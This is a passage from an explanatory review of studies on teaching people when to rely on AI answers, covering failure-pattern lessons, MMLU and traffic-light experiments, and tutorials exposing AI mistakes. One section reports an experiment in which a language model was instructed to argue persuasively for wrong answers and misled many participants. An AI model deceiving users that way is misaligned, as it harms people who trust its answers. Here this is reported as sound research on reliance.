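People used the AI's answer more often after the full lessons, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%. So telling people where an AI fails does not have to make them distrust it in general, at least when the same lessons also tell them where it does well. The researchers did not test this increase for significance, and based on the standard errors, it could be between almost nothing and about 18 points. The lessons without descriptions produced nearly the same increase.

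Participants were told to press the button only if the AI had helped them, not if they had reached the same answer themselves. The percentages therefore measure how often people felt they needed the AI, so they may understate its influence. People also saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the results can't show how often they switched to a right answer (RAIR) or resisted a wrong one (RSR).

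Greater use of the AI can't by itself explain the improvement. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so using its answer more often on random images would have changed nothing. For nine extra uses in every 100 images to produce 5.4 more correct decisions, at least six in ten of them would have had to replace a wrong answer with a right one, which would mean people were remarkably good at choosing when to use the AI. Some of the gain probably came from catching more of the AI's mistakes or getting better at reading blurred photographs.

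### Recommendations on the screen

Software can check whether a new image falls inside one of the regions and, if it does, show the advice and description beside the AI's answer, much as Cabrera's notes appeared on the items they applied to. People who saw these recommendations without taking the lessons were right on 81.4% of images. That was not significantly different from the accuracy of people who had neither lessons nor recommendations or, judging by the standard errors, of people who took the full lessons.

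When recommendations were added to the lessons, accuracy was 79.9%, lower than with the lessons alone, and people used the AI's answer on 66.5% of images. This group was about as accurate as the AI, as expected of people who mostly adopt its answers. But the same people used the AI far less when the recommendations were absent, and people who saw only the recommendations used it on 21.4% of images. The paper does not explain why the combination had such a large effect.

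MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that people who received only recommendations performed worse and took longer. Mozannar suggested that they "get confused and don't know what to do". They were slower on the traffic lights, but their accuracy dropped only on the exam questions.

### Did the descriptions make the difference?

One group's lessons contained only examples and feedback. People practised on images and learned whether they and the AI had been right, but saw no descriptions, accuracy figures or galleries. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing failure examples without a stated rule. The group did not improve significantly, so Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the full lessons came from more than familiarity with the task.

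That conclusion goes further than the data. One group improved significantly compared with no lesson and the other did not, but the two groups differed by only 2.2 points. The researchers did not test that difference, and the standard errors imply a range from about −1.5 to +6 points. The full lessons also used regions from IntegrAI, while the shorter ones used regions from DOMINO, an algorithm that looks for groups of images where a model often errs, without accounting for people's habits. Better-chosen regions could have produced the whole difference.

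Another reason for doubt is that most of the descriptions were far vaguer than the night-time highway example. One covered "various scenes of city streets and highways" with varying weather, traffic and signs, which would fit almost any image in the collection. Seven of the ten mentioned traffic lights, so users would have had to solve the task to tell whether the description applied. The researchers wrote these descriptions with an earlier prompt that they say worked slightly worse. Stringham and colleagues later found that IntegrAI's descriptions also did not accurately recover known failure patterns of language models.

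There is some informal evidence that people used what they had read. The researchers asked participants how they decided when to rely on the AI and had GPT-4 summarise the answers. According to the summary, people who had taken the full lessons were more likely to mention road type and the presence of cars.

A better argument for supplying descriptions is that people often get the pattern wrong when they have to find it themselves. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images, with a model's errors marked, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. They then checked 136 of the descriptions on new images, counting a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that object. Only 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups chosen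 by the DOMINO algorithm and 35% for errors picked at random.

Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the groups that algorithms had chosen, at least one student described a different pattern from the others. Descriptions that fitted most of the images were no more likely to be correct than others. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out similar images that the model handled well. For example, a reader shown a page of missed stop signs in the snow would think snow was the problem, even if the model had found most other snowy stop signs. IntegrAI's full lessons partly guard against this by reporting the AI's accuracy over the whole region.

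These students had studied machine learning and saw 20 images at a time, while people in the shorter traffic-light lessons practised on one image at a time. If the students often drew the wrong conclusion, the traffic-light participants were even less likely to draw the right one.

A randomised comparison of rules and examples found no advantage in combining them, although it taught people the task instead of the AI's failures. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained people to spot fake hotel reviews using written guidelines, ten examples or both. One guideline was that genuine reviews are more specific about a place's layout. The examples highlighted the words an AI had used to classify each review, and the AI had classified all ten correctly.

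Lai and colleagues trained people to identify fake reviews, with 80 in each group. Accuracy was around 60% after every kind of training, and no kind was significantly better than another. Still, 90% of those who received both guidelines and examples called the training useful, significantly more than among those who saw only randomly chosen examples. In an earlier study with 16 students, all 12 who saw examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered and made up their own reasons.

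## Teaching the failure patterns of a language model

In the traffic-light paper's second experiment, Mozannar and colleagues used the same method to teach people about GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. This time the lessons did not improve people's accuracy.

### Lessons that did not improve exam answers

The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers used 14 of them: five subjects in which GPT-3.5 did significantly better than its average, five in which it did significantly worse, and four in between. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and its one-sentence explanation. The full lessons covered seven kinds of question, which the IntegrAI software had found and described. Participants then answered 15 questions in each setting.

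| | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per question | Corrected p, against AI with no lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 52.8% | – | 30.6 | below 0.001 |
| AI alone | 72.9% | – | – | 0.230 |
| AI, no lesson | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 | – |
| Full lessons | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 | 0.792 |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 | 0.101 |
| Full lessons and recommendations | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 | 0.747 |

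Judging by the standard errors, the true effect of the lessons could be anywhere from about −5 to +4 percentage points. On-screen recommendations without lessons seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the drop in accuracy weakly significant, but after their correction for multiple tests it could be due to chance. People who saw the recommendations also used the AI less, which hurts accuracy when the AI is 20 points more accurate than they are.

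The comparison group already knew a good deal about the AI's failures. As with the traffic lights, everyone first read a card. It gave the overall accuracy of the AI (69%) and of people (50%), then the AI's accuracy by subject, which was 86% in psychology and sociology, for example, but only 44% on moral scenarios, 43% in machine learning and 42% on global facts. The card therefore described failure patterns, with error rates, in words that anyone could match to a question, and the experiment tested whether lessons add anything to such a card. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the card may have helped the comparison group.

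They give two other reasons for the result. One is that the AI is so much more accurate than people that they should rarely override it. Suppose a user can answer half the questions in every subject. Going by the card, they should ignore the AI only on machine learning, global facts and moral scenarios, where they would gain 7, 8 and 6 points. Their average gain across all 14 subjects would be 1.5 points, too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Users could gain more only by recognising individual wrong answers.

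*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) discusses a more general hypothesis, that human-AI teams are most likely to excel when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. They were about equally accurate on the traffic lights, where the lessons did help.

The other reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty. Some said that the question did not contain enough information to answer it, which warned users about that answer more precisely than any lesson could. More recent evidence suggests that explanations can give such warnings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations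 written by a language model got 72.5%. But even with explanations, people answered correctly only 47.5% of the time when the model was wrong, so failure information might still have helped.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the exam-question lessons had failed. GPT-3.5's errors might have had no pattern worth teaching, or the software might have described the patterns badly. People might also have learned the patterns without any effect on team accuracy.

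To judge whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern

Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths questions and gets 200 wrong. Three possible patterns in its errors might look like this:

| Pattern | Questions | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
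|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversions | 60 | 30 | 15% | 1 |
| Word problems | 600 | 150 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 4 | 2% | Infinite (no right answers) |

Unit conversions are worth teaching because they come up fairly often and the model gets half of them wrong. Word problems account for most of the errors, but the model fails on only a quarter of word problems, barely more than its overall error rate of a fifth. A user warned about word problems would doubt 450 right answers to catch 150 wrong ones. The model gets every Roman numeral question wrong, but most users would never need that warning.

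Stringham and colleagues set the cut-off for teaching a pattern at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They stress that the right cut-off depends on the stakes, and that in medical diagnosis even one error in four might justify a warning.

Neither measure accounts for users' accuracy without the AI. People in the exam-question experiment were right 52.8% of the time on their own, so on average they would gain from ignoring the AI only where it was wrong more than 47.2% of the time, an error ratio of about 0.9. For patterns with error ratios between 0.5 and 0.9, advice such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable", an example from the paper, would make a typical participant less accurate. A milder instruction to check these answers carefully could still help. IntegrAI's method of choosing patterns avoids the problem because it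 compares the AI's errors with people's.

### Real patterns and how well software describes them

Stringham and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist by grouping questions under labels people had already given them and calculating both measures for each group. In the maths part of MMLU, all five subjects passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5, so the pattern there was "maths" as a whole. In the health part, two subjects passed, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors. Law, physics, chemistry and philosophy also contained subjects that passed, while history and biology did not.

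The researchers also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one requires, such as multiplying fractions. Five skills passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. Stringham and colleagues excluded one skill as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%. If that score reflected a real failure and not a scoring fault, it would be the easiest pattern to teach.

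The patterns existed, so the lessons failed for some other reason. The researchers next tested whether software could find the patterns without the labels, using four methods. They had another language model rate how closely each resulting description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings were close to a human judge's.

The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. It scored 4.47 on GPT-3.5's errors in MMLU maths but only 2.86 on Claude 3 Sonnet's errors in school maths. IntegrAI scored 2.40 on the MMLU maths errors and no more than 3.25 on any set, even though the researchers had given it the number of patterns to find, which a developer would not usually know.

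Stringham and colleagues consider descriptions rated 4 detailed enough to teach, while those rated 3 often omit key aspects and can mislead. For abstract algebra, a description rated 4 mentioned "field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups", which a mathematics student could look for in a question. IntegrAI's description, rated 3, referred to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would help the student much less.

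They conclude that poor descriptions may explain why the exam-question lessons failed. This is plausible, but some of the descriptions were specific. One covered marketing, "including pricing strategies, branding, communication", and others named psychology, sociology and US politics. Users would have had little trouble recognising such questions. The accuracy figures by subject on the card and the small room for improvement seem at least as likely to explain the result.

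### What happens when the model is replaced

On the same school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns above the cut-off, GPT-4o had one, and the three Claude 3 models had between four and seven. Stringham and colleagues point out that two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about teaching these patterns just because they chose different models, since one pattern is much easier to learn than five.

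Documentation of a model's failures can mislead users once the model improves. Suppose a model gets half of all fraction problems wrong, and a user who can solve 60% of them alone learns from a warning to reject its answers. The user's accuracy on these problems rises from 50% to 60%. If the developer then installs a new model that gets only 10% wrong, the user could reach 90% by accepting its answers, but stays at 60% by following the old warning. The outdated warning now lowers the user's accuracy by 30 percentage points, three times as much as it originally raised it.

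GPT-4o's remaining pattern covered only 11.2% of its errors, so a user who had learned it perfectly would still have no warning about the other 89%. Better models may thus have fewer patterns worth teaching while still making many scattered mistakes, and GPT-4o is already an old model. Developers can lower the cut-off to find more patterns, as Stringham and colleagues suggest for highly accurate models, but each warning will then apply to more correct answers.

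Users' reports could help developers keep failure patterns up to date. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for collecting them and gives failure rates by topic and type of request. Users reported failures in 31.6% of cases in academic research and 29.0% in academic coursework, the highest rates of any topic. These rates come from only 38 and 62 cases, too few to show that the two topics differ. Users can report only the failures they notice. One user asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources and found only four useful. Someone who accepted the whole list without checking would have reported nothing, so the true rate of such failures is almost certainly higher.

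In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that users notice when a model has improved or got worse only if they learn the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

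When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Participants had only five conversations, and the models were trying to persuade them. But people who could not detect a model that was wrong every time are unlikely to notice when an update fixes a model's errors with fractions. Developers who change a model therefore have to tell users which old warnings no longer apply.

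### Predicting when the model will fail

Stringham and colleagues suspected that people in the exam-question experiment had learned more than their accuracy showed. They repeated the study with the same questions and the same descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, but changed the task. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were unsure. They then studied the descriptions, practised with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

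The researchers first tried to recruit people online, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task. They then recruited 20 people from their own circle, doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Eighteen of the 20 scored higher after the lessons. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large relative to the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88).

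There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants also knew the researchers, who could explain what they were looking for. People without graduate training in computer science improved more than the others (20 percentage points versus 11), which is encouraging for ordinary users. But after the lessons, at least one person still got only a quarter of the questions right.

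The results varied greatly by subject. The last column here comes from the card in the exam-question experiment:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons | GPT-3.5's accuracy on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | 42% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | 60% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% | 59% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | 44% |
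| Questions that fit no description | 0% | 63% | – |

The descriptions named global facts and mathematics but not moral scenarios or machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the nearest description they had. One description was that the AI did well on sociology, and participants seem to have extended this to moral questions. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons but on only three afterwards, and their earlier guesses were more accurate. The card listed moral scenarios and machine learning, with accuracies below 50%, so a plain list of subjects would have covered the cases where the descriptions misled people most.

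The fall in machine learning is harder to interpret. Participants apparently associated these questions with the description of mathematical problems, on which the AI was supposed to be weak, so they expected it to succeed less often. The researchers scored this as a mistake. But GPT-3.5 got only 43% of machine learning questions right, so expecting failure was reasonable, even if participants misapplied the description to reach that view.

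Part of the explanation may be what the score measured. The main text describes it as a test of whether people can anticipate the AI's errors. According to a caption in the appendix, it measures whether users chose the correct option "based on the onboarding", which would make it a test of whether they applied the lessons as intended. These measures can differ because an AI that usually fails on one kind of question still gets some of those questions right.

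The researchers included five questions that fitted no description in each set of 20, to check whether people would apply the lessons too widely. After the lessons, participants correctly recognised in 63% of cases that no description applied. The 37% failure rate suggests that many people do apply what they have learned too widely.

Scores on these five questions rose from 0% before the lessons to 63% afterwards. This shows very little about participants' understanding of the AI, because they could not know whether a question matched a description before they had read any. If the five questions counted like the other 15, they alone added about 16 percentage points to the average score (63% of a quarter). Given the figures for the two groups of participants, the average gain over all questions was between 11 and 20 points. Most of the improvement, and possibly all of it, could therefore have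 come from these five questions.

The large gains on global facts and elementary mathematics are still good evidence that people can learn a clearly named failure pattern, but the study does not show that the lessons as a whole made people better at predicting the AI's errors.

### Error prediction or team accuracy

Whatever this study's weaknesses, testing how well people predict a model's errors can reveal learning that doesn't show up in team accuracy. If team accuracy does not improve after a lesson, the test can help developers tell whether people missed the lesson or understood it but had no better answer of their own.

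However, a person's answer to whether they would use the AI depends on both how often they expect it to be right and how well they could do without it. Someone who expects the AI to be wrong half the time should still use it if they could only guess among four options themselves. Stringham and colleagues' scoring could treat that sensible decision as a failure to learn. A better test would ask people how likely the AI is to be right and, separately, whether they would use its answer.

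People may also predict errors well in a test but ignore what they know when they have a task to complete, much as the question-answering participants often failed to follow their own accurate notes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would classify pictured meals as containing at least a certain share of fat. In another, people made this judgment themselves with the AI's help. Both experiments used the same two styles of explanation, but people trusted and preferred one style when predicting the AI's answers and the other when making decisions. A developer who had tested only predictions would therefore have misjudged which style users prefer when making decisions.

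Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to think about the AI, while a real task lets them focus on the decision and pay less attention to the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) adds that prediction tests are therefore likely to give more optimistic results than tests of real decisions. Participants in the 2020 study predicted what the AI would decide rather than whether it would be right, but a test of error prediction also draws attention to the AI.

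A measure between the two is how much people will pay to use the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The price was random, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so they did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

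People who had seen the AI fail once bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. If they had expected the AI to keep succeeding at the rate they had observed, and had not minded risk, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids therefore fell by only $0.06 between one failure and five, while the AI's record would justify a fall of $0.20. This may not be a mistake, because participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

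The bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones. Average bids show only how much people rely on the AI overall. But researchers could use the same method after a lesson on failure patterns to see whether people bid less only for the tasks they were warned about.

Error prediction can't replace team accuracy as a measure of whether failure information improves reliance decisions. The exam-question lessons may have taught people something about GPT-3.5, but there is no sign that the lessons improved their decisions. Error prediction is most useful alongside team accuracy, to explain results like this one.

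### A pattern that users can act on

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a classroom study, measured both how students used a chatbot and how well they completed their work. Some pupils aged 13 to 15 first attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised judging and improving prompts (the instructions a user types) on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini.

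Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The failure pattern was therefore that vague prompts lead to poor answers. This pattern is likely to persist across models, unlike a weakness in global facts.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
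| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The pupils who had attended accepted fewer vague prompts, but there was no reliable difference for complete ones. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only about one point higher, which was only just significant (p = 0.040).

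The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker students on average, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier study by Puppart and Aru (2025), in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. The results may differ because a student can see that a prompt is vague and knows to add the missing details. But a wrong recommendation may look just like a right one, and a student who suspects an error still has to find the right answer.

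## Tutorials that expose an AI's mistakes

The lessons on GPT-3.5 taught people which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. A simpler kind of tutorial shows people a few cases where an AI fails and lets them draw their own conclusions. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this kind in two experiments. In both, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, so the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR.

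### Feedback on four logic questions

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people short passages, each with a four-option question that tested logical reasoning. The researchers were interested in the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate their ability. People who overrate themselves see less reason to take advice, so the researchers hoped a tutorial would improve reliance by correcting their view of their own ability.

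Participants answered six questions, then four, then another six. The AI was right on four of the first six, two of the middle four and four of the last six. For 124 participants, the middle four questions were the tutorial. After each one, a page showed the right answer, the AI's advice and the participant's own final answer. Participants who had got the question wrong also read why the right answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other 125 participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

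The tutorial therefore contained two failure examples, each with the question, the AI's wrong answer and the right one. It did not describe a failure pattern. The written explanations addressed the participants' mistakes, so participants who answered correctly when the AI was wrong saw the AI's mistake without an explanation.

After each round, participants estimated how many of the six questions they had got right. Among those who took the tutorial, 50 had overestimated their score in the first round and 37 had underestimated it. The two groups then moved in opposite directions:

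| | Overrated themselves: before | After | Underrated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

He and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. All three falls among people who had underrated themselves were significant at this threshold, but none of the improvements among people who had overrated themselves were. People whose first estimate was exactly right did not change significantly.

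The paper suggests two explanations for the falls. People who had underrated themselves may have come to believe that they were better than the AI. Or seeing the AI fail may have caused algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Both explanations imply that people followed the AI less often after the tutorial. But this group switched to the AI's answer about as often as before (48% of disagreements, compared with 47%), and more often in the wrong cases.

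### Lucky and unlucky first rounds

Chance could explain much of this pattern through regression to the mean. Suppose someone gets four of the six questions right on average and always estimates four. If they happen to get five right in the first round, they count as having underrated themselves, and their score will probably fall in the second round with or without a tutorial. If they get three right, they count as having overrated themselves, and their score will probably rise. The two groups' accuracy was 27 percentage points apart in the first round and four points apart in the second, as one would expect if luck had separated them. RSR is especially unreliable here because the AI was wrong on only two questions per round, so each person's RSR depended on two answers at most.

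The paper does not report a comparison between these people and others who had misjudged themselves but did not take the tutorial, which would show how much of the change was due to chance. It does compare everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and finds no significant difference in the second round on any measure of accuracy or reliance. He and colleagues suggest that the benefit to one group and the harm to the other cancelled out, but a tutorial that affected nobody would give the same result.

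The tutorial's clearest success has a similar weakness. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, a highly significant improvement. But this analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and whose estimates could therefore only stay the same or get worse. Some improvement among the rest was likely even without a tutorial.

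He and colleagues also report that, among people who had overrated themselves, better self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of the improvement in accuracy. They measured self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score. If someone estimates four both times and their actual score rises from two to three, their overestimate shrinks from two questions to one. Self-assessment and accuracy would therefore be related even if the tutorial had taught people nothing about their own ability.

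Overrating oneself may not cause people to ignore good advice. In the first round, people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged themselves accurately. This fits the researchers' theory, but participants estimated their scores after receiving the advice. Someone who rejected a correct answer from the AI lost a mark, which made them more likely to have overestimated their score. It is still plausible that failure examples help people who overrate themselves and harm people who underrate themselves, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

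Chiang and Yin (2022) found that a different group benefited from lessons about machine learning. As He and colleagues summarise the experiment, the lessons reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task and did not affect the reliance of people who were bad at it. They describe the lessons as revealing the AI's brittleness but do not specify whether learners saw actual mistakes. In the logic experiment, by contrast, the people whose results got worse were those who had underrated themselves, a group that included more than half of the top quarter of scorers (35 of 63).

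An earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) clearly tested the effect of describing a failure pattern. People who read a short warning that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data became less likely to over-rely on the model in such cases.

### Looking for the AI's mistakes in hotel reviews

In *To Err Is AI!*, the 2024 experiment with hotel reviews, He and colleagues asked people to "debug" the AI by looking for its mistakes themselves. The 234 participants judged ten reviews, went through a middle phase with eight more, and then judged another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten. It also highlighted the ten words that most influenced each label.

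In the middle phase, 177 participants took a tutorial based on eight reviews. Each highlighted word was shaded on a five-step scale to show how strongly the AI had treated it as a sign of a deceptive or a genuine review. Participants corrected any shading they thought was wrong and decided whether the AI's label was right. They then saw whether the label was right and which words they had missed. The researchers had set the correct shading by hand, using written guidelines such as "deceptive reviews tend to contain more superlatives". The other 57 participants, the control group, judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

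The lesson was meant to teach people that the AI's labels can be wrong and that the words it highlights don't always help in spotting a wrong label. The researchers chose reviews so that the highlights and guidelines together made the right answer easy to see in only half of them.

Participants must have seen four failure examples, since the AI must have been right on four of the eight reviews and wrong on the other four. The paper's list of the reviews has the AI wrong on six, but this is almost certainly a misprint. Two of the list's four entries are identical, and the list omits right labels with unhelpful highlights, which the paper includes when describing the lesson's order. The sentence after the list also states that right and wrong labels were balanced.

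The next table shows the results for everyone who took the lesson and for the 58 people who saw the AI's mistakes first:

| | All lesson groups: before | After | Mistakes first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 68% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
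| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

He and colleagues predicted that the lesson would help people estimate the AI's accuracy and improve their reliance, and that the order of the reviews would matter. The results supported none of these predictions. Accuracy fell significantly, by about 0.4 reviews out of ten, and people did not get better at resisting wrong labels. Even if they had, the possible gain was small, because only two labels in each set of ten were wrong and accepting every label would have given 80% accuracy.

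### Whether the lesson caused the drop

The comparison with the control group makes it doubtful that the lesson caused the fall in accuracy. He et al. calculated how much each person's results changed between the first ten reviews and the last ten, and found no significant difference among the four groups, one of which was the control group. The paper does not give the control group's scores before and after, so readers can't tell whether that group's accuracy also fell.

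Tiredness is one possible cause, and it would have affected everyone. The study took participants an average of 51 minutes rather than the planned 30, and those who took the lesson rated it mentally demanding. Participants may also have paid less attention to the last ten reviews because they had already read 18. The experiment provides no evidence that the lesson helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

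Trust ratings fell slightly after the lesson, but not significantly. In the logic experiment, they rose only slightly, from 2.996 to 3.016 on a five-point scale.

### Showing the mistakes first or last

One lesson group saw the eight reviews in random order. Another started with correct labels and helpful highlights and ended with wrong labels and unhelpful highlights, and a third saw that sequence in reverse. He et al. expected a bad first impression of the AI to have a lasting effect on reliance.

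The paper emphasises the third group's results because RAIR fell furthest there, from 0.43 to 0.29. But after the lesson, this group's RAIR was almost the same as the average for all three lesson groups, 0.30. The fall was larger mainly because the group had started higher, probably by chance, since the groups did not otherwise differ before the lesson. The group's RSR did not fall.

The paper finds partial support for an effect of order in the number of people who did at least as well as the AI on the last ten reviews, not counting those who just accepted every label:

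| Group | Did as well as the AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's best work first | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Control, no lesson | 11 of 57 | 19% |
| Mistakes first | 9 of 58 | 16% |
| Random order | 9 of 59 | 15% |

A difference of five people between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. The control group also did better than two of the three lesson groups, so the results in the table support dropping the lesson as much as reordering it.

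The order may have had more influence on people's confidence in their own answers. Confidence rose after the lesson among people who saw the AI's best work first. In the other two lesson groups, it dipped but soon returned to its usual level. He and colleagues advise against opening a tutorial with an AI's weaknesses. Following this advice takes a developer no extra work, but the experiment doesn't show that it improves decisions.

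### Lessons with too many errors

The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the lesson but on only a fifth of the others. The researchers chose this mixture to balance the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and participants never learned how accurate it was overall. A participant could reasonably have assumed the lesson was a fair sample and concluded that the AI was no better than chance. If so, the lesson taught them to reject advice they should usually have accepted. This is an inference, because the researchers did not compare lessons with different shares of errors. The tutorial on logic questions also overrepresented the AI's errors, though by less. The AI was wrong on half of the questions in that tutorial and on a third of the others.

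Participants' estimates support the inference only slightly. After each set of ten reviews, they estimated how many the AI had got right. People who took the lesson estimated 6.0 on average before it and 5.9 afterwards, when the true figure was eight. The largest drop, from 6.0 to 5.6, was in the group that saw the mistakes first. The averages for all participants imply that the control group's estimate rose a little, from about 5.3 to 5.5. The lesson may therefore have kept some people from realising how good the AI was, but most of the underestimation predated the lesson.

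These estimates also suggest that participants had misjudged the AI more than themselves. On average they believed they had got about 6.5 reviews in ten right with the AI's help, and the actual figure was 6.4. People who believe they are right more often than the AI will naturally prefer their own answers. Learning that the AI was right eight times in ten might have helped them more than seeing four of its mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

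The lesson also did little to help people work out which labels to reject. According to the paper, the AI's labels in the lesson were right or wrong at random. The mistakes would then have been random errors of the kind that Schemmer and colleagues describe, with no pattern to identify. Participants could still learn to read reviews more critically, or notice when the highlighted words contradicted the guidelines. But they couldn't learn which kinds of review the AI was worse at, because its accuracy didn't depend on the kind of review.

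In both papers, He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show an AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Their own tutorials already did this in one sense, because the AI was right half the time. But people did not learn where the AI was strong or weak, which the traffic-light lessons had tried to describe.

### Seven ChatGPT mistakes for school students

The lesson in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) showed more varied failures. It was a short text for Estonian students aged 18 or 19 in their last year of school. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on prompts, and described the chatbot's limitations with seven screenshots of real failures. In one, ChatGPT mistook a question about time for simple arithmetic. In another, it said the statesman Jaan Tõnisson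 was a wrestler and Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist, and a caption named the actual medallist, Martin Klein.

The researchers randomly assigned 19 students to read this text and 17 to read only its introduction, which covered ChatGPT's strengths. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others. They didn't answer the puzzles before seeing ChatGPT's answers, so RAIR and RSR don't apply.

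| | Lesson with failures | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted right answers | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The lesson did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but it raised under-reliance from 19.1% to 36.8% (p = 0.025). Students who read the lesson were more sceptical of ChatGPT's answers in general and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

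Students also gained little from rejecting wrong answers. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right one 22 times (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. At that rate, the lesson gained each student about 0.1 correct puzzles by leading them to reject more wrong answers, but lost them about 0.7 by leading them to reject more right ones. The loss would probably be smaller in real life. In the experiment, students who rejected a right answer could not solve the puzzle themselves, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options.

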